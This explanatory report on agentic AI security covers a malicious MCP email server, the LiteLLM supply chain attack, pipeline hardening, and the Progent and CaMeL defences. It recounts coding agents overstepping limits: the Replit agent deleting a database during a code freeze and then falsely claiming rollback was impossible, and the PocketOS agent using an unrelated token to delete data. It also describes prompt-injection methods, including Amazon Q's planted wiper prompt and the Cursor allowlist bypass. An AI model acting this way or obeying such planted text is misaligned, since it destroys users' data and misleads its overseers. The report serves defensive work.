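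The agent correctly called the email tool when a user asked it to send a message, but the tool also sent the message to an extra recipient. Prompt injection defences would not have caught this, and neither would a person who approved the email, because the tool added the recipient after the agent called it. A malicious email library in an ordinary program could have stolen messages in the same way. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman argues MCP servers are worse because companies don't list or vet them. Companies can correct this by changing their habits.

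Nobody knows how many emails the publisher received. ThaiCERT counts 1,643 downloads in total, and Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 exposed emails. That estimate is based on download counts, which are weak evidence of how many people sent email through the package. The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its publisher, but installed copies would have kept forwarding mail until their owners removed them.

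### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. Agent frameworks such as CrewAI and Microsoft GraphRAG depend on it, so developers may have it installed without having chosen it. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions after stealing credentials from its build pipeline.

Help Net Security's summary of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* starts its account in February, when an automated attacker called hackerbot-claw exploited badly configured GitHub Actions workflows in several open source projects. In the next documented step, on 19 March, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from there to packages on npm, another security scanner and then LiteLLM.

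LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy to look for vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, identify three weaknesses:

- The pipeline didn't specify an exact version of Trivy, so it downloaded and ran a compromised one.
- All steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

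A vulnerability scanner has no need to publish software, yet it ran beside the credentials for doing so.

On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. They left the source code on GitHub unchanged, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages contained a program that looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers) and anything in environment variables. The program sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A developer's laptop or a build server could hold many such credentials, each of which might give access to another system.

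*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI. InfoQ (2026) quotes a developer whose Mac became so slow that it needed a forced restart, which was an obvious clue that something was wrong. Malware that slowed machines less noticeably might have stayed on PyPI for longer.

Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. Help Net Security says three hours, as does text from the security company Snyk, republished in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from Shi's AI Notebook, reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. That count seems to be the source of the "nearly 47,000" that Help Net Security reports for three hours.

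The shorter time, 46 minutes, is at least compatible with the count of 47,000 downloads. Snyk puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 109,000 in 46 minutes. The malicious versions would then have made up about 43% of downloads, and older versions the rest. The number of victims may be lower than 47,000, because an automated build may download the same package many times a day.

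On 27 March the attackers also published malicious versions of a package from Telnyx, a communications company. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) treats both attacks as consequences of the Trivy compromise.

### What hackerbot-claw did

Help Net Security says anyone who downloaded the malicious LiteLLM update also received hackerbot-claw. It also says the bot, once launched, stole LiteLLM's publishing token and uploaded the packages without human direction. If that were true, an autonomous agent would have carried out one of the year's largest software supply chain attacks.

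The accounts from those who dealt with the attack don't support this. LiteLLM describes the malicious code as a credential stealer, and PyPI calls it credential-harvesting malware. LiteLLM doesn't mention hackerbot-claw in either of its accounts. Snyk and Datadog both attribute the campaign to TeamPCP, a group with several aliases.

The bot may still have played a part earlier. Datadog's timeline starts on 19 March, so something stolen in February could have helped the attackers reach Trivy. The evidence from LiteLLM and PyPI shows that a compromised scanner exposed a publishing token and that someone used the token to distribute malware. It doesn't show that an AI agent ran the attack, and the weaknesses in LiteLLM's pipeline would have been just as useful to a person.

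### Projects and advisories

Of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, the 28 coding agents include the five fastest-growing. OWASP also counted the security advisories each project had published, which are notices that describe a flaw and usually its fix. Help Net Security lists the five highest counts:

| Project | Type | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
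| AutoGPT | Agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Agent framework | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

A project's flaw count depends on how many researchers examine it and whether its owners publish what they find, so n8n's higher count doesn't mean it is more than twice as dangerous as Claude Code. Popular projects attract more scrutiny, and a careful team that discloses every flaw will look worse than one that fixes flaws silently. The count also gives a minor bug the same weight as one that exposes every secret in a pipeline.

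An advisory count can miss serious flaws, as Comment and Control shows. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, but *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that all three vendors had patched without public advisories. The count also omits risks that don't come from a bug, such as an agent whose token covers a whole organisation. A company choosing an agent would learn more from what the agent can reach by default and how quickly its vendor has fixed serious flaws.

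Frequent releases make the advisories harder to use. Seven of the surveyed projects publish updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A security team that takes a week to review an update from one of these projects would not finish before the next one came out.

### Protecting a pipeline

The most effective measure is to keep secrets out of any job that reads outsiders' text. Microsoft gives similar advice, based on Meta's Rule of Two, for workflows that read such text and can also change things or send data out.

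The invented company might want an agent to sort new issues on its public documentation repository. One job can run the agent without a publishing token or cloud role and ask it to choose "bug", "question" or "duplicate". A second job, which uses no model, checks that the answer is one of those three words and applies the label. A hijacked agent could then mislabel an issue but do little else. If the first job passed a file or free text to a second agent, the company would recreate the Codex flaw, because the file or text could contain the attacker's instructions.

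The agent still needs a key to reach its model, and Microsoft's researchers obtained this key. A separate program outside the job can attach the key to each request, so the agent never holds it. If that isn't practical, Microsoft advises using a different key for each workflow and setting alerts for unusual use. A thief could still run up a bill, but the company could cancel the key without stopping its other workflows.

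Workflow tokens should be read-only by default, with write access only for the jobs that need it. A hijacked agent with a read-only token can't change the code or post a comment through GitHub, although it may still leak data through a log or a web request. In GitLost, the data came from private repositories that the agent could read, so a company should also limit which repositories its agent can read.

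Pinning a dependency means specifying exactly which version to use. LiteLLM's own Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, used pinned dependencies, and customers who ran it were unaffected. For components in GitHub Actions, the safest pin is a commit hash, a long identifier calculated from the contents. A label such as "v1" is weaker because whoever controls the repository can move it to different code.

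A pinned component receives no security fixes until someone updates it, and a careless update can bring in malware. LiteLLM now plans to wait before adopting new versions. A one-day delay would have avoided both the malicious LiteLLM packages and the malicious Cline release, but it would also delay urgent fixes by a day.

A signature lets users check who produced a component and whether anyone has altered it since. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0, but the March attack came through PyPI packages, so the packages need a similar check. Signing would expose a package uploaded with only a stolen publishing token, provided that users verified the signature and the signing key was stored separately from the token. It would not have exposed postmark-mcp, whose publisher could have signed the malicious version as easily as the fifteen clean ones.

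LiteLLM has also separated testing, scanning and publishing into isolated environments, and it is replacing its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. Akamai reports that Telnyx has made the same change to its credentials. The separation would have made the biggest difference in March, because a compromised scanner could still have run but would have had no publishing token to steal.

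## Deployment and deletion rights

The attackers in the LiteLLM case had to steal a publishing token before they could change software that other people ran. An agent with deployment rights can change live software without stealing anything, and it can do serious harm by mistake.

An agent can delete data even if it has no way to send it out, as with the support agent that could delete accounts from a closed network. A company whose customer records are stolen still has its own copy, but after a deletion it has only its backups, if those survived. A single command can delete the data in seconds, before anyone reads the agent's message about it.

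Some of these changes are easy to undo. If the invented company's coding agent releases an invoice page that displays every date incorrectly, an engineer can restore the old version within minutes. But if the new version also rewrote the dates in the customer database, restoring the old page won't repair them. If the agent emailed the faulty invoices to customers, the company can only send corrections.

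### Tool misuse, cascades and rogue agents

In a live system, tool misuse (ASI02) may involve a deployment command or a database connection. Snyk's *Agentic tool misuse and exploitation* notes that either prompt injection or flawed planning can cause this misuse, even when the agent stays within its permissions.

OWASP's entry on Cascading Failures (ASI08) focuses on "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", as quoted by Adversa AI, a security vendor. Suppose the coding agent releases a broken payment page. Without breaking their own rules, a monitoring agent could mistake the errors for an attack and shut down the payment service, and a billing agent could then suspend every customer whose payment failed.

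A single command that takes 500 customers offline has a large blast radius (everything one agent or credential can damage or expose), but it isn't a cascade in this sense. OWASP's definition also mentions "systemic impact", which could cover any big outage. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* takes the narrower view that a problem limited to one agent normally belongs in another category. The narrower view is more useful because the fixes differ. Reducing one agent's permissions would have prevented the 500-customer outage, whereas stopping a cascade also requires limits between agents. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and segmentation, which give people time to stop a bad signal before every agent has acted on it.

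Rogue Agents (ASI10) overlaps with tool misuse (ASI02), since any agent that deletes the wrong database has gone beyond what Microsoft calls its "intended scope". Sotiropoulos adds that rogue agents may evade monitoring or create tasks for themselves. A reasonable test is whether the agent keeps departing from its instructions after being corrected. By that test, one bad deletion during an assigned task would be tool misuse, and a series of forbidden changes would be rogue behaviour.

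### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it in ordinary language. The app was for members of SaaStr, a community he founded for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's production database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

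Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, and when some database queries came back empty, it ran the commands that destroyed the data. The freeze existed only as text in the prompt, and SaaStr found that Replit had no way to enforce it. The app also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised, so the agent could reach the live records during ordinary development work.

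Fortune (2025) reported that the agent afterwards called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had destroyed months of work. It also wrote that it had "panicked". These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context. The claim about months of work was false, since SaaStr had been building the app for nine days.

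The agent's most damaging statement was telling Lemkin that he could not recover the data with a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the system, because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the rollback had worked and that Replit had been wrong.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite this case as an example of ASI10, which they associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The agent's repeated changes during the freeze support that label. The evidence of concealment is weaker, because SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent may simply have guessed that a rollback was impossible. Sotiropoulos's slides also describe the lost database as Replit's, but it belonged to SaaStr's project. Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03)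 fits at least as well as ASI10, since a development task did not justify access to live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes:

- automatic separation of development and production databases;
- better rollback, including a restore function that needs one click;
- access for the agent to Replit's internal documentation;
- a planning mode in which the user can discuss changes without the agent making any.

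Separating the development and production databases is the most important of these measures. SaaStr believes it would have prevented the deletion entirely, but doubts that the planning mode can enforce a freeze while the agent is building. Replit's current documentation describes this separation, in which the published app uses the production database while the editor keeps using the development one.

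Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known more about how often AI gives false answers, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. More scepticism could have led to a faster recovery, but it would not have stopped the agent from accessing the database.

### Amazon Q

A few days before Lemkin lost his database, an outsider put destructive instructions into the extension that connects Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension since its launch.

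The person who claimed responsibility said they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and received administrator credentials. Version 1.84.0, released on 17 July, contained their text. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the text instructed the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete files and cloud resources. The hacker said they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done much more damage.

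AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that an attacker used an overly broad GitHub token in the project's build configuration to add code to the repository. The release process automatically included that code in the next version. AWS revoked the token and released a clean version, 1.85.0. It found that the malicious code had reached users but changed nothing in any customer's environment, because the attacker had made a syntax error that kept it from running.

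OWASP has classified this case as both tool misuse and a supply chain attack. The supply chain label fits better because the code never ran, so no agent misused a tool.

A more obedient agent would have kept Lemkin's data safe on Replit, because his agent had the right instructions and broke them. But obedience does not help when the instructions are hostile, as they were in the Amazon Q case. If the code had run, an obedient agent would have tried to wipe the user's computer, and a model that refused or misunderstood would have been safer. A narrow cloud role on the developer's machine would have limited the loss of cloud resources in either situation.

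### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

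The agent had to find a credential for this, and it found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deletions. In nine seconds, a single request from the agent deleted the database and the backups that Railway stored in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

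Railway recovered the deleted data. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and says that PocketOS got all its data back, which Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, but the deletion had made the customer's backups appear unavailable. The loss was therefore temporary, though a rental company serving customers on Saturday could not have known that.

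The two accounts agree on the command and on most of the platform's weaknesses. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays deleting backups too. Abdelwahab also admits that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS had a token for its entire account, and that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, which customers could restrict to one environment such as staging. Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens would have helped in many cases. But the limits he lists restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows. A token for managing the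 live app's domains would apparently still have let its holder delete the app's data. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but designed them for outside applications that act for a user.

Railway's newer MCP server gives agents a fixed set of tools, which limits what they can attempt, and its short-lived tokens avoid leaving a permanent one on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he writes that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

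Cursor's agent had been given written rules against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane treats this as a confession. Like the Replit agent's apology, the explanation was written after the event, but the agent's claim that it thought the volume was staging-only at least fits the task it was doing. Crane draws a sounder lesson from the failure itself, that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

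He concentrates on Cursor and Railway and says less about PocketOS's own backups. A company that copies its database to a separate provider every 24 hours will lose an average of 12 hours of data if the database is deleted at a random time. PocketOS's fallback was about 90 days old, so it stood to lose roughly 180 times as much.

ASI03 is the OWASP category that best fits this incident, because the agent used a credential that its task did not justify. The incident would have been a clearer case of ASI02 if PocketOS had given the agent that token to manage storage. Crane writes that the failure "cascaded down" to his customers, but no other agent acted on the first one's mistake, so ASI08 adds little. ASI10 also fits poorly. The agent came up with its own plan to delete the volume, but Crane doesn't describe it resisting correction or hiding what it had done.

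### Kiro at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, another of Amazon's coding agents, had caused an outage at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary, engineers let the agent work on a problem, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper's sources said the outage lasted 13 hours. They also said Kiro normally needed approval from two people to make changes but was running with its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

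Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "user error" and "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that any developer tool with the same role, or a person working by hand with that role, could have caused the same problem. It has since required a second engineer's review for production access.

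Critics disputed this explanation. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false", and no public evidence shows who is right. Docker argues that a typo would have been user error, but that giving an autonomous agent this much access was a structural decision. The argument is fair, though Docker has an interest in making it because it sells software for isolating programs.

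The accounts conflict less than they seem to. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person could have misused the same role, but an engineer who knows that customers are using a service will rarely delete it to fix a fault, so the same excess permission may be more dangerous when an agent has it. Amazon implicitly accepts part of this criticism by having a second reviewer check the access before any person or agent can use it.

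This incident is less well documented than the PocketOS one, where the customer and the hosting company both published the command. It would fall under ASI03 if the agent's role gave it more access than the job required, and under ASI02 if Amazon intended the agent to have that access.

### Accidents and attacks under one permission model

Of these incidents, only Amazon Q involved an attacker. OWASP argues that the difference matters less than companies think. In its June 2026 report on agentic security, it cites Replit as a reason to stop assigning AI safety and AI security to separate teams, according to Help Net Security. Safety here means preventing harm that a system causes by itself, and security means preventing harm by an adversary. Cybersecurity News (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

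1. An agent in production can call other systems, change code and alter live data without a person carrying out each step.
2. Its permissions set the limit on what it can do, whatever leads it to act.
3. A mistaken agent and a hijacked agent have the same permissions.
4. An excessive permission is therefore a safety flaw and a security gap at once.
5. A company should govern, monitor and respond to both kinds of failure together.

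The first four steps hold up well. PocketOS's agent found the Railway token without any help from an attacker, but an instruction planted in the staging code could have made it look for the same file. Replit's shared database would have been just as exposed to a hijacked agent. "Permissions" in step 2 has to be read broadly, because nobody had assigned the Railway token to the agent. The term has to cover everything the agent can reach, including credentials it was never assigned, and a company that checks only the official list of permissions will miss some of that access.

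The fifth step is harder to justify in full, because some controls help with only one of the two problems.

| Control | Against an accident | Against an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No access to live data from the test environment | Would have prevented the Replit deletion | Keeps a hijacked test agent away from live data |
| A token restricted to the task's resources and actions | Would have prevented the PocketOS deletion | Also limits a thief who copies the token |
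| A delay before deletion becomes final | Works if someone notices in time | Doesn't stop theft, and fails if the attacker can skip the delay |
| Backups that the agent's credentials can't delete | Allow recovery | Allow recovery, but don't stop theft |
| Filters for planted instructions | Do nothing about a bad plan | Stop some hijacks |
| Signed releases with a separately stored key | Do nothing about a bad plan | Can expose an unauthorised release |
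| Accurate documentation for the agent | Reduces wrong guesses | Barely affects a determined attacker |

The controls that guard against both attacks and agent mistakes mostly restrict or reverse actions. They work regardless of why the agent acted, so neither an attacker nor a confused model can bypass them with a persuasive reason. The controls that guard against only one of these depend on the cause. A filter for hostile text would not have helped Lemkin, because his conversation contained none. Better documentation might have stopped Replit's agent from giving false advice about rollbacks, but it would not have stopped the hostile instructions planted in Amazon Q.

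A control that guards against both accidents and hijacking may need different settings for each. Read-only access to the customer database prevents an agent from accidentally deleting records, so a team concerned only with accidental deletion might add no other limits. But a hijacked agent could still read every record and send it to a thief, so the security team would also have to limit which records the agent can read and where it can send them.

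A failure that is rare enough to ignore in ordinary use may still be a serious vulnerability, and a test on ordinary tasks will probably miss it. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder only when a file has a very unusual name, which happens once in 100,000 tasks. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a year would expect this accident about once a decade, but an attacker who discovers the fault can supply such a file every time.

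Permissions also can't remove a danger that is part of the agent's job. An agent that deletes expired customer accounts for the invented company must be able to delete accounts, but the company can limit how many. If the agent normally deletes 20 a day, the database could block any deletion after the fiftieth that day. A mistaken or hijacked agent could then delete at most 50 accounts a day, a manageable number to restore from a backup.

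OWASP is therefore right that one group should decide what an agent can access and check that the company can restore anything the agent destroys. The company still needs people who understand attackers, and others who understand why models misjudge ordinary tasks.

A joint response makes particular sense in the first hours after a deletion, when the company may not know whether it was an accident. Restoring the database would be enough after a simple mistake, but an attacker who planted the instruction or copied the token could delete the restored copy too. The company should therefore cut off the agent's access and replace every credential it could have read before restoring the data.

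## Least privilege and least agency

A company can decide in advance how much its agent will be able to reach if it makes a mistake or is hijacked, even though it can't predict which will happen. Engineers have had a rule for this since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

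They justified the rule mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also helps investigators. If only one of the invented company's agents can change repository settings and a private repository becomes public, the company has one agent to examine instead of a dozen.

OWASP added a second rule, least agency, with its agentic Top 10 in December 2025. TechRepublic describes it as granting agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks", and the security vendor Aikido defines it in almost the same words. A company needs both least privilege and least agency, although Auth0, which sells login software, writes of moving from the first to the second because agents have introduced autonomy as a new variable.

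### Access and autonomy

Suppose the company's agent can only refund orders, up to $50 each, and nobody reviews its decisions. Its access matches its job, so it satisfies least privilege. But if customers discover a sentence that always gets the agent to issue a refund, and 1,000 of them each claim $50 over a weekend, the company could lose $50,000 before anyone looks at the accounts.

Another agent moves old projects to a new server. It has administrator rights over all 40 repositories, far more than any single step needs, but an engineer must approve each command. Planted text can make the agent propose a disastrous command, but it won't run unless the engineer approves it. The agent's weak point is its token, because the harness enforces the approval step and a thief who copies the token can use all of those rights without approval.

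Least agency is related to "separation of privilege", a principle in the 1975 list. Under that principle, a lock should need two keys where possible, as a bank's safe-deposit box does, so that no single accident or deception can open it. The engineer's approval is a second key, but only for requests that go through the harness.

### Counting the excess

A little set notation makes the two rules easier to compare. Let G be the permissions a company has granted to an agent and R the permissions its current task requires. The excess is everything in G that isn't in R:

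excess = G − R.

The coding agent's token covers 40 repositories. Suppose it grants five permissions in each: reading code, writing code, changing settings, managing access, and deleting the repository. The agent then has 40 × 5 = 200 permissions. Fixing the date on the invoice page requires two of them, reading and writing code in the invoice repository, so the other 198, or 99%, are unnecessary for the task.

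| Token | Pairs granted | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| All repositories, all five permissions | 200 | 198 |
| All repositories, reading and writing code | 80 | 78 |
| Invoice repository, all five permissions | 5 | 3 |
| Invoice repository, reading and writing code | 2 | 0 |

The count's main fault is that it treats every pair as equally dangerous. The token in the third row has a much smaller excess than the one in the second, but it can delete the invoice repository, while the second row's token can read all 40 repositories but can't delete any. A company that fears theft should prefer the third row. One that fears deletion more could weight each pair by the damage it allows and add up the weights, but somebody would have to estimate them. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and the count is best used the same way, with an excess of 198 treated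 as a reason to look at the design again.

To define least agency, let U be the part of G that the agent may use without asking anyone. Least privilege shrinks G towards R, and least agency shrinks U. For the refund agent, G equals R, but U equals G. For the migration agent, G is very large and U is empty. An attacker who hijacks an agent can immediately do anything in U, and one who steals its credential can do anything in G.

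### The case for cutting access

The argument for least privilege has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent will sometimes follow a planted instruction or make a mistake.
2. The harm it can then do is limited by what it can access.
3. A company can remove access that a task doesn't need without stopping the task.
4. The company should therefore remove that access.

Few people dispute the first premise. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) found that, without any added defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o and 6.8% against one running on Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are old now, and newer Claude models did much better in the July 2026 tests, but the premise requires only that agents are occasionally hijacked or make mistakes.

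The second premise is true only if "access" includes what an agent can do by combining its permissions. In Sotiropoulos's "clean old items" example, after the deletion, the agent uses its permitted email tool to send a summary and the affected data to an outsider. Every call is within policy, and an administrator who reviewed the deletion and email tools separately could reasonably have approved both.

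Some permissions are dangerous in combination, which strengthens the case for cutting access because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. A set of n permissions contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 200 permissions make 19,900 pairs. Most are harmless, but nobody is going to check them all. Meta's Rule of Two avoids this problem because it requires checking for only one dangerous combination of three broad properties.

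The limit in the second premise can also be high enough to allow serious harm. Even with no excess permissions, the coding agent can write to the invoice repository, and a hijacked agent could use that permission to change the bank account number printed on every invoice. Shi and colleagues say their system cannot prevent this kind of harm. Their example is an attacker who tricks an agent into favouring the attacker's product among several valid options. Limiting access cannot stop this, because the agent's job is to choose one of those products.

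### When nobody knows what the task needs

The third premise is the most doubtful. It holds for the invoice fix, where an engineer could name the two permissions beforehand, but people also give agents tasks whose requirements become clear only during the work. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At the start, the agent needs only to search the mailbox. After reading the list, it must also summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, which takes three more tools.

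In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action an agent takes outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. They assume an oracle that supplies this set, but concede that the set is "often not known in advance".

A company could grant the agent every permission Alice's list might conceivably require, but the agent would then again have more than it needs. The company could instead start with few permissions and let the agent gain more as it learns more. But an attacker could then also request permissions in an email, which would reach the agent in the same way as Alice's. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a similar problem with ordinary programs. They found fixed permissions fairly easy to design, but warned that letting running programs request changes adds a great deal of complexity.

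The objection is correct that a company often can't reduce the excess to zero, but the company still has reason to reduce it, because even an open-ended task doesn't require every permission. An agent investigating an unexplained bug may need to read any of the 40 repositories and change code in any of them, which justifies 80 pairs. The company can still withhold the other 120, which cover settings, access and deletion, without making the bug harder to find.

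### The Cursor allowlist

In the terms above, Cursor's list of approved shell commands, or allowlist, defined U. It did little to limit G, because a listed command could still do anything the user's account allowed unless something else restricted it.

NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, a vulnerability record published in January 2026, describes how the list failed. Some commands built into the shell could run without being on the list or approved by the user. Through prompt injection, an attacker could use them to change environment variables that influenced the approved commands. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10, and Cursor fixed it in version 2.3.

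Cursor's allowlist failure is a hard case for least privilege because textbooks recommend allowlists. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to list what a program may do instead of what it may not. They expected that a mistake in such a list would usually block something legitimate, which people notice quickly. Cursor's mistake instead allowed too much, because Cursor never checked built-in commands against the list. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper covers this problem under a separate principle, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object.

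The list also checked only a command's name, even though its effect depended on the environment too. A user who approved a command expected it to do what it normally does, but after the attacker changed the environment, the same command did something else.

A company should therefore be wary of counting permissions from the list in an agent's settings, because U may be larger than that list. A limit is more dependable when the system that holds the resource enforces it. If GitHub issues a token for one repository, no shell command can make that token valid for the other 39. A sandbox around the shell helps in a similar way, because its limits apply to every command.

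### Progent's rules for each task

Progent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, adapts permissions to the task. It sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a policy, a list of rules about tool names and inputs. A rule might allow Slack messages only to the user "alice". Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message and can try another way to finish the task.

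Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it. The model sees only the user's request and the list of tools when it writes the first draft, so an outsider's text can't influence that draft. As the agent works, the model proposes changes based on what the tools return, which may contain planted instructions.

Progent therefore checks each change. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

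A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. The solver doesn't interpret the emails, so a persuasive one has no effect on it.

In the task from Alice, the first policy allows only the search for her email. The model then proposes three more tools based on her list, and this expansion needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient, which takes effect without approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if that instruction leads the model to propose an email-sending tool, the solver flags the change as an expansion,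 and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its real tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced the rate to 0%.

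The low attack success rate in the main experiments came from the model's policy drafting rather than the guarantee against unapproved expansion. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically, so the solver's warnings blocked nothing. The first policy alone cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Automatically refusing all expansions was safer than approving them, and human review brought the rate to 0%, although the researchers assumed a reviewer alert enough to reject a malicious recipient.

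Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so an agent that made 50 changes in a day would ask a person about three of them, few enough to consider properly.

Two details of the AgentDojo test favoured Progent. Shi and colleagues left out two travel attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because they don't claim that Progent stops such attacks. They also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the agent's read access was not limited to what each task needed. The definition of "non-sensitive" would matter a great deal to a company worried about customer records.

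*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on other grounds. It notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it misses attacks that make the agent give its user false information. The paper also warns that hand-written policies are prone to error, and that text planted in a tool's output may lead the update mechanism to relax a limit. The solver can flag a relaxed limit, but someone still has to refuse the change.

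Progent can also miss tool calls when it runs as a proxy. This setup requires no change to the agent's code, but it doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent, so a company that uses it with a coding agent could leave the built-in shell unchecked. Building Progent into the agent takes a few lines of code and covers those tools too.

### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a concrete version of the "Dual LLM" pattern, which Willison published in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and plans the sequence of tool calls. A quarantined model reads the emails and web pages, and can only process text. If an email contains an instruction to delete a folder, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that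 model has no tool for deleting anything and can't add a step to the plan.

The user's request thus takes the place of a written policy, and the privileged model turns it into a plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. Those defences were removing tools in advance, marking outside text as untrusted, and repeating the user's request after that text.

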